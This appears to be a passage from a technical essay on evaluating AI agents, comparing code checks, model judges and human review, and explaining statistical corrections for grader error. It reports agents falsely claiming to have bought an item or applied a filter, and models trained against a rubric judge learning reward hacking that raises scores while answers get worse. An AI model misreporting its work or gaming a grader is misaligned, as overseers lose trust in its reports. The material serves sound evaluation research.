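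| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 69.8 | 83.1 |

The rules rejected 44 per cent of the runs that the experts considered successful. The judge rejected only 17 per cent of these, but 30 per cent of the runs it passed were failures. The ratio of reported to real successes, which equals recall divided by precision, was about 0.67 for the rules and about 1.19 for the judge. The rules therefore understated the agents' success rate, and the judge overstated it.

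These errors affected some agents more than others and changed their ranking. The table shows success rates, in per cent, on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks.

| Model behind the agent | Experts | Official rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 27.6 |

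The experts scored GPT-4o 9 points above Qwen2.5-VL, but under the rules it scored 4 points below. Lù and colleagues use this to criticise the rules, yet Qwen2.5-VL also scored higher with their GPT-4o judge, which might have been expected to favour GPT-4o's runs. With at most 100 WebArena tasks, Qwen2.5-VL's leads under the rules and the judge amount to only a few runs each. The gap between the rules and the experts is 17 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Qwen2.5-VL, which is harder to attribute to chance.

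The judges' mistakes resemble the one in the airline run. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent added it to the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed to have applied it, and the judge accepted the claim. A program could have checked whether an order existed in the first run and whether the filter was active in the second.

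The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In both, the judges passed too much faulty work. The code checks had different results because they measured different things. A reservation's status has only a few possible values, so a program can compare it exactly, but a correct answer in ordinary language can take many forms. The quality of the rules varied widely even within *AgentRewardBench*. Experts agreed with every pass the rules gave on one set of workplace tasks, but with only a quarter of the passes on a benchmark of open-ended web research.

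The judges were also older models, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. But until someone rewrote the rules, they would still reject the same correct answers.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Another way to evaluate code is to ask a project's maintainers whether they would merge it, meaning accept it into the project. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38 per cent of its runs. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none that a project could merge without more work.

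The second result is weaker evidence against the tests than it sounds, because 11 of the 15 submissions had failed them. Only the other four bear on whether passing the tests is enough. Three of these four implemented the main function correctly, but the reviewers rejected them for other faults, such as missing documentation or too few tests written by the agent. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed.

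In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by five models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They did not know which patches came from people and which from models, and they accepted only about 68 per cent of the human ones.

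METR divided each model's merge rate by this figure to allow for the reviewers' own inconsistency. If maintainers accepted 34 per cent of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score would be 34 / 68, or 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 35 points before it. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58 per cent and an average unadjusted merge rate of about 23 per cent.

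The size of the gap depends on the acceptance rate of 47 human patches. A sample this small is consistent with a true rate of about 54 to 80 per cent, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. The basic finding holds across this range, but METR's confidence intervals do not include the uncertainty from the small sample.

Some maintainers rejected patches that did not fix the reported issue or that broke other code, which the tests should have caught. Others objected to the quality of the code, which the tests do not measure, so those rejections do not mean that the tests were wrong. A high score on SWE-bench Verified might therefore be a fair measure of how often a model fixes the issue but a poor measure of how often a project could use its work. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because METR did not let them revise a patch after a first review, as human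 developers usually can.

METR found little sign that tests fail patches maintainers would accept. It had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they would have accepted a patch for only one issue. These patches were not a random sample, so the true rate could be higher. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), people reviewed 90 patches already labelled by a stricter set of tests. They changed eight of the 60 "wrong" labels to "correct" and three of the 30 "correct" labels to "wrong".

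Stricter tests can create new errors while removing old ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an effort to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The developers first revised or removed new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required details of the original fix. The resulting tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

### Claims that something does not exist

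Suppose the heat-pump report also says, "No trial has measured savings in flats." No source is likely to state this directly, so a reader needs to know whether the agent looked for such a trial. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a system that checks this from the trace without a model judge. For each question, a person approves a list of the places the agent should search, the documents it may read and the cutoff date for its evidence. A program then compares the list with what the agent did.

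In the main example, the agent had to find out whether someone had created a certain page in a simulated company's records. The agent answered that the page did not exist, but it did, and the agent had never opened it. Flynt showed the question and the answer to two model judges, which scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1, while *GroundEval* scored it 0.000.

This zero is easy to misread. It is the score for the answer, which was wrong, and a simple comparison with the correct answer would also have given zero. The trace had a separate score of 0.273. *GroundEval* combines the two as follows:

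combined score = (wₐ × answer score + wₜ × trace score) × (1 − v)²

Here wₐ and wₜ are weights, and v measures how often the agent broke rules about access and dates. For questions about absence, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. The agent broke no such rules in this run, so its combined score was 0.7 × 0.273, or 0.191.

The judges saw neither the trace nor the correct answer, so the example shows how much a grader can miss when it reads only the final text. It does not show that a judge with that information would fail. Flynt argues that such failures are common, but tested one model on 96 questions and reports the judges' scores for only this response.

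Checking the trace is more useful when the answer happens to be right. An agent that says "no such page exists" without searching may be correct by luck. A program that checks only the answer would pass it, but *GroundEval* would give it a low trace score. Scoring the trace this way requires a complete list of places to search, which is possible for a company's own records but not for the whole web. For the claim about flats, a program could confirm that the agent had searched for such trials, but someone would have to judge whether it had searched enough.

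*GroundEval* also depends on how its author defines each property. In another example, the agent had to decide whether a human resources employee could have known about a design discussion. The expected answer was no, because her role did not allow her to read meeting transcripts. But someone who attended a meeting would know what people said there without reading the transcript. The program therefore checks whether an employee had permission to read the records, which is narrower than whether she could have known about the discussion.

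Flynt states that style, persuasion, creativity and subjective quality are outside the system's scope. The system also has no access to evidence placed directly in the agent's prompt, because the trace records only what the agent's tools returned.

### Using both graders on the same run

Code checks and judges can make different mistakes, so a team might fail any run that either grader fails. Im did not test this combination, but the published counts allow a rough estimate of its results. GPT-5.6 Sol, judging without the policy, caught 34 of the 53 runs with a wrong decision about a write. It missed six forbidden writes, all of which the write rule caught. Together, the judge and the write rule would have caught at least 40 of the 53 runs and possibly all 53, while the state check caught 40. They would also have failed 11 to 13 of the 55 fully correct runs, compared with nine for the state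 check.

The exact result depends on how much the two graders' other verdicts overlap, which a team would need to measure on its own agent. The team would also need to know in advance whether each task requires a write, which is the hardest information to get outside a benchmark.

Combining the two can also introduce errors that neither would make alone. Some of Im's safeguards had a model check each proposed write against the policy before the agent could carry it out. The safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden writes, which occurred in 11.1 per cent of runs without them. In one retail run, the checking model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status began at character 950 of the tool result, but the program that prepared the model's input had cut off each message after 800 characters. The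 safeguard then ended the run without making the change. The judge that graded the conversation passed the run, but the state check failed it.

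## What can be inferred from a score that contains grading errors

An evaluator who knows how often a grader errs can work out how far those errors have moved an agent's score, and can sometimes correct it. The calculation uses three numbers:

- θ (theta), the true pass rate, meaning the share of runs that deserve to pass;
- se, the grader's sensitivity, here the share of sound runs that it passes;
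- sp, the grader's specificity, here the share of faulty runs that it fails.

This follows papers on correcting scores, which swap the two names used for the first table of airline runs.

### How errors move a score

Some of the grader's passes go to sound runs and the rest go to faulty ones. Adding the two gives the observed pass rate, p:

p = θ·se + (1 − θ)(1 − sp)

Suppose 800 of an agent's 1,000 runs are sound, and the grader correctly passes 90 per cent of sound runs (its sensitivity) and correctly fails 90 per cent of faulty ones (its specificity). It passes 720 sound runs and 20 faulty ones, so the agent scores 74 per cent when its true pass rate is 80 per cent. The score is too low because the grader wrongly fails 80 sound runs but wrongly passes only 20 faulty ones. With the same grader, an agent with a true pass rate of 20 per cent would score 26 per cent, six points too high.

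*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true pass rate at which a judge's bias changes direction. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, that rate is 75 per cent. This judge overestimates the pass rates of agents below that level and underestimates those of agents above it.

Rearranging the formula shows what happens to the gap between two agents:

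p = (1 − sp) + θ(se + sp − 1)

Youden's J is se + sp − 1. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. If the grader has the same error rates for two agents, a true gap of ten points between them appears as 10 × J points, or eight points when J = 0.80.

### Correcting the score

Solving the same equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

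For the agent that scored 74, the formula gives (0.74 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.80, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate se and sp by comparing the judge with human labels, which adds uncertainty. If the judge grades n runs, and people have labelled m₁ sound runs and m₀ faulty ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately:

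[p(1 − p)/n + θ²·se(1 − se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²·sp(1 − sp)/m₀] / (se + sp − 1)²

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 runs and people have labelled 100 runs of each kind. The corrected score is 80 per cent, give or take 7 points at 95 per cent confidence. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 74 per cent, give or take 2.7 points, and that interval excludes the true rate. Grading a million more runs with the judge would only narrow the corrected margin from 7 points to about 6, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

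Lee and colleagues simulated this 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates. The usual 95 per cent interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95 per cent of the time. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The corrected intervals were again reliable, but they spanned 18 to 27 points, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

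### When the correction fails

The correction divides by J, so it multiplies any error in p by 1/J. The error rates Im reports for the main airline-study judge give an se of about 0.968 and an sp of about 0.076, so J is about 0.045. At that value, a one-point change in p moves the corrected score by about 22 points.

The correction for the judge's errors is unstable in Im's data. In the weighted sample of 120 labelled runs, the judge passed about 94.9 per cent, and the correction recovers the human estimate that 56.8 per cent of runs were sound. Across all 2,160 runs, the judge passed 95.6 per cent, which the same formula corrects to about 72 per cent. A pass rate of 97 per cent would give 104 per cent, which is impossible. The state check has a J of about 0.64, so a one-point change in its pass rate moves the estimate by only 1.6 points.

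The correction also fails if the error rates are measured on runs that differ from those being scored. Suppose an evaluator tests a judge on planted faults and finds that it catches 90 per cent of them, but it catches only 70 per cent of the faults that agents really make. If the true pass rate is 80 per cent and the judge passes 90 per cent of correct runs (a sensitivity of 0.90), it passes 78 per cent of all runs. Using the catch rate for planted faults, the evaluator corrects this to 85 per cent, which is further from the true rate than the raw score was.

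The labelled set can have a different share of sound runs from the test set, since se and sp describe grading accuracy on sound and faulty runs separately. But sound runs must be equally easy to grade in both sets, and so must faulty runs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can become biased or unstable when a judge is more accurate on some parts of a test set than on others. Its method can use different error rates for different parts, but an evaluator then needs enough labels in each.

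### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

An evaluator with 200 human labels could ignore the judge and report the share of the 200 runs that people passed. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to get more out of those labels. The evaluator runs the judge on a large set of unlabelled runs and on the labelled ones, then calculates:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the large set + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate on the labelled set)

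Suppose the judge passes 74 per cent of 10,000 unlabelled runs. On 200 labelled runs, people pass 78 per cent and the judge passes 72 per cent. The judge's pass rate was six points too low, so the corrected estimate is 74 + 6 = 80 per cent. The labels alone would have given 78 per cent, but the judge passed fewer of the labelled runs than of the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly worse than average.

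The method works because the evaluator only has to estimate the difference between the judge's verdicts and people's. If the two usually agree, this difference varies less from run to run than people's verdicts do. A refined version weights the judge by how closely its verdicts track people's. The table compares the methods for 200 randomly chosen runs, assuming a true pass rate of 80 per cent, a judge with se = sp = 0.90 and unlimited judge verdicts.

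| Method | Margin at 95 per cent confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±5.5 |
| Correction with se and sp | ±5.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.3 |
| The same, with the best weight for the judge | ±3.8 |

The ordinary correction is barely better than using the labels alone here. By Lee and colleagues' formula, it is never better if the judge is right less than about 85 per cent of the time on both sound and faulty work. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

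Correcting a score with se and sp has the advantage that an evaluator can reuse the same values for a new agent if the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference generally needs new labels for each agent. With a poor judge, however, its weighted version relies on the labels. For Im's judge, the gain from adding the judge's scores would be about 1 per cent, equivalent to having 121 labelled runs instead of 120.

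### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on this approach in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier: LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data*. If the judge agrees with the reference labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, even unlimited judge verdicts can at most double the effective number of labels. An evaluator who needed 1,000 labels without the judge would still need at least 500 with it.

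The proof has two steps. First, the largest gain any unbiased method can achieve is 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Second, ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge's agreement rate is at least 50 per cent but no higher than the model's true score.

The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels is low because many of the judge's fail verdicts are wrong when most runs succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95 per cent of runs, and the judge is right 90 per cent of the time on both successful and failed runs. Of 1,000 runs, the judge fails 95 that succeeded and 45 that failed, so about two-thirds of its fail verdicts are wrong. Adding its verdicts to 200 labels gives an estimate only about as precise as one from 268 labels alone.

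For the agent with a true rate of 80 per cent, the same judge makes 200 labels as informative as about 428 would be without it, which is more than double. This is consistent with the theorem because the judge's agreement rate of 90 per cent is higher than the agent's score. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes a fraction ε as many errors as the model it evaluates, it can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 2/ε. Here ε is one half, so the limit is a factor of four.

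The limit therefore matters most for very successful agents. Many agents fail often on hard benchmarks, and checking whether a report meets a criterion can be much easier than writing the report, so a judge may save more than half of the labels. The theorem also assumes that the labelled runs are a random sample. More elaborate sampling could save somewhat more labels, but in the researchers' tests it rarely saved more than half for the best models.

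In the paper's experiments, the gain stayed below a factor of two on both multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. The models tested are old, but the theorem does not depend on which models an evaluator uses.

### How errors reverse a ranking

If a grader has the same error rates for every agent and is more likely to pass correct work than incorrect work (J is positive), its errors shrink the gaps between agents' scores but keep the agents in the right order, apart from sampling noise. If the error rates differ between agents, the order can change.

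| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Observed pass rate | 0.740 | 0.746 |

B appears better than A because the judge misses twice as large a share of B's faults. This could happen if B writes more fluent closing messages after failed tasks. Correcting each score with that agent's own error rates ranks the two correctly. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 0.80 for A and about 0.81 for B, so B still wrongly ranks first, by a wider margin than before.

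*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case, comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
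| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the mistake much larger. Both intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have thought the result was clear. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead, but its interval did not contain the true lead.

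Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. This check would have given clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference in J could have been due to chance. The two models' accuracy in mathematics differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Finding no difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing error rates when two models are close in accuracy.

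A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank agents wrongly. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the reference labels on a share r of runs, its score for an agent can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. With 95 per cent agreement, the judge could rate one agent 5 points too high and another 5 points too low. Without further information about the judge's errors, only a gap of more than 10 points between two agents' scores establishes which is better, and leading models often differ by much less.

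They also describe a case in which the ranking reverses completely. Suppose a judge marks two-answer questions by comparing each model's answer with its own, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. On those extra questions, a model loses a point for being right, so the best model gets the lowest score. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but when Llama 3 70B supplied the reference answers for a general knowledge benchmark, the order of the top ten models still changed considerably.

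### Twenty criteria, each judged correctly 90 per cent of the time

A judge can err on each criterion in a rubric. If it has a 90 per cent chance of being right about each of 20 criteria, and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. On average, it gets two criteria wrong per report. The best judges that Peng and colleagues tested were about 90 per cent accurate on coding traces.

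The effect of grading errors on a score depends on how the evaluator combines the verdicts. Suppose a report meets 16 of 20 equally weighted criteria, so it should score 80 per cent, and the judge has an independent 90 per cent chance of grading each criterion correctly. The judge will credit 14.8 criteria on average, for a score of 74 per cent, and random errors will typically move the score 6.7 points above or below that. The errors have a larger effect if a report must meet every criterion to pass, because even a flawless report will pass only 12 per cent of the time.

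Averaging over 100 such reports reduces the typical random error from 6.7 points to about 0.7, but it does not correct the six-point drop from 80 to 74. Even with a million reports, the average would be very close to 74.

The random part may not shrink this quickly either, because errors on different criteria are often related. A judge that misunderstands a report's main table may misjudge every criterion about it. If the errors in k verdicts each have variance σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is:

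σ² × [r + (1 − r)/k]

When r = 0, the variance falls towards zero as k grows, but when r > 0, it never falls below σ²r. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging 20 verdicts reduces the variance about as much as averaging four independent ones, and no number of verdicts reduces it more than five independent ones would. The same formula applies to a panel of judges, so adding models with similar learned tendencies reduces the variance only slightly.

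An evaluator who knows of a bias can try to remove it, for example by adjusting scores for length, but longer answers may really be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found in simulations that such an adjustment did more harm than good once the correlation between quality and the feature being adjusted for exceeded a threshold. The threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on how biased the judge was and how many items it was ranking. The evaluator needs human labels to find out whether the correlation exceeds the threshold for a given judge.

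### Selecting work by its score

Teams also use judges to decide which work to keep, and then the share of passed items that are good matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate reports are good and the judge has se = sp = 0.90. The judge passes 90 of the good reports, but it also passes 90 of the 900 bad ones. Only half of the reports it passes are good, even though it grades 90 per cent of all candidates correctly.

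A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes. A second judge with the same error rates but independent errors would pass 81 of the 90 good reports and 9 of the 90 bad ones, so 90 per cent of the reports it passed would be good. Asking the first judge again would leave the share of good reports near half if it repeated its verdicts, as Im's judge nearly always did.

Choosing the highest score creates a similar problem. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of an agent on 200 runs each, and all 20 would score 74 per cent in the long run. The highest of the 20 scores will still average about 80 per cent, by chance alone. This false gain grows as the team tries more versions. Testing the chosen version on new runs removes the effect of chance, but not any advantage the version gets from the judge's consistent errors. *Time to REFLECT* reports a further difficulty with selection, which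 is that judges had trouble picking the sound version of a run from among several faulty ones.

### Training on a score

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection thousands of times. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge grades them against a rubric, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. If the judge wrongly rewards some kind of answer, the model will produce more of it, so the judge's error rates measured before training may no longer hold afterwards.

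The effect was observed before rubric training. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that training a model too long against a learned score eventually lowers the model's results on a more trustworthy score.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured how the judge's errors change during training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. Every 25 steps, three stronger models that had no part in the training also graded the answers. The researchers then calculated what share of the training judge's newly credited criteria all three models rejected.

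| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39 to 65 per cent | Rose from 63 to 75 per cent |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15 to 21 per cent | Stayed at 19 to 28 per cent |

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, most of the apparent new progress on both kinds of question was recognised by no panel member. Performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, HealthBench performance was still improving at the end.

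The two training judges also made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. This is evidence that judges share biases, but a model wrote the descriptions that the researchers used to sort the mistakes, which could have made the two judges' mistakes look more alike.

The rubric itself can also mislead training. In the medical experiment from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model's HealthBench score on each question's own criteria (coverage) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' criteria that the researchers kept out of training (appropriateness) fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

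The same model judge gave both scores, so a difference between judges does not explain why they moved in opposite directions. The fall was smaller when the judge came from the same family as the training judge, which is a reason to evaluate a trained model with a judge from another family. No clinician graded the answers, so the size of the measured fall depends on how well the judge applied the physicians' criteria.

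The researchers traced part of the problem to how the rubric added up points. When they grouped the same criteria so that a model earned credit only for meeting a whole group, the physician-criteria score recovered about a third of its loss. Their full method scored 36.8, well above 26.0 but far below the untrained model's score. The untrained model's answers were more cautious and met fewer of the ordinary criteria, so neither model was better on both measures.

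Rubric training does not always make answers worse. In writing, two independent judges preferred the trained model in nearly every pair. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1 per cent of pairs and the other in 90 per cent. A paper that used only one of these judges could have reported clear success or clear failure in science, depending on which judge it used.

Developers can watch for these problems during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and tracks the gap between their scores. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split the rubric score into separate qualities and found that some fell steadily while the total rose. The first method can reveal a judge's errors and the second can reveal a poor trade-off between criteria, but neither can detect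 a quality that is missing from the rubric, so someone also has to read the answers without using the rubric.

### What a report needs to state

Readers can make these calculations only if a report gives them the necessary figures. Fiedler proposes a checklist for judge-based results, which includes the judge's error rates, whether compared models share them, and which sources of uncertainty the confidence intervals cover. For agents graded by both code and judges, a report should state:

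- **Code checks and judgements separately.** They have different errors, and a single average hides which part of the score needs correcting. Code checks need error rates too if people have reason to doubt that their rules match the property being measured.
- **The judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and what it was shown.** Changing any of these can change se and sp. After a change, the evaluator can run the new judge on the same labelled runs without paying for new labels.
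- **The label sample.** This includes its size, how the evaluator chose the runs, who labelled them and how often the labellers agreed.
- **Error rates for each agent, with confidence intervals.** The raw score should appear beside the corrected one. If an agent has too few labels for its own error rates, the report should say so and make a weaker claim.
- **The share of runs left undecided.** Readers also need to know whether the score counts them as passes, counts them as failures or leaves them out.
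- **Any earlier use of the judge.** If the same judge helped to select or train the agent, the evaluator needs new labels from the finished version.

In an invented example, a judge grades 1,000 runs of one agent, leaves 40 undecided and passes 710 of the other 960, or 74 per cent. People label a random 200 of the decided runs without seeing the verdicts, and find that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both about 0.90. With weighted prediction-powered inference, the estimated true pass rate among decided runs is 80 per cent, plus or minus 4 points. Over all 1,000 runs, the estimate is 77 per cent if every undecided run was faulty and 81 per cent if every one was sound. These two figures don't yet allow for the same sampling error. A rival agent with a corrected score of 78 per cent could easily be just as good.
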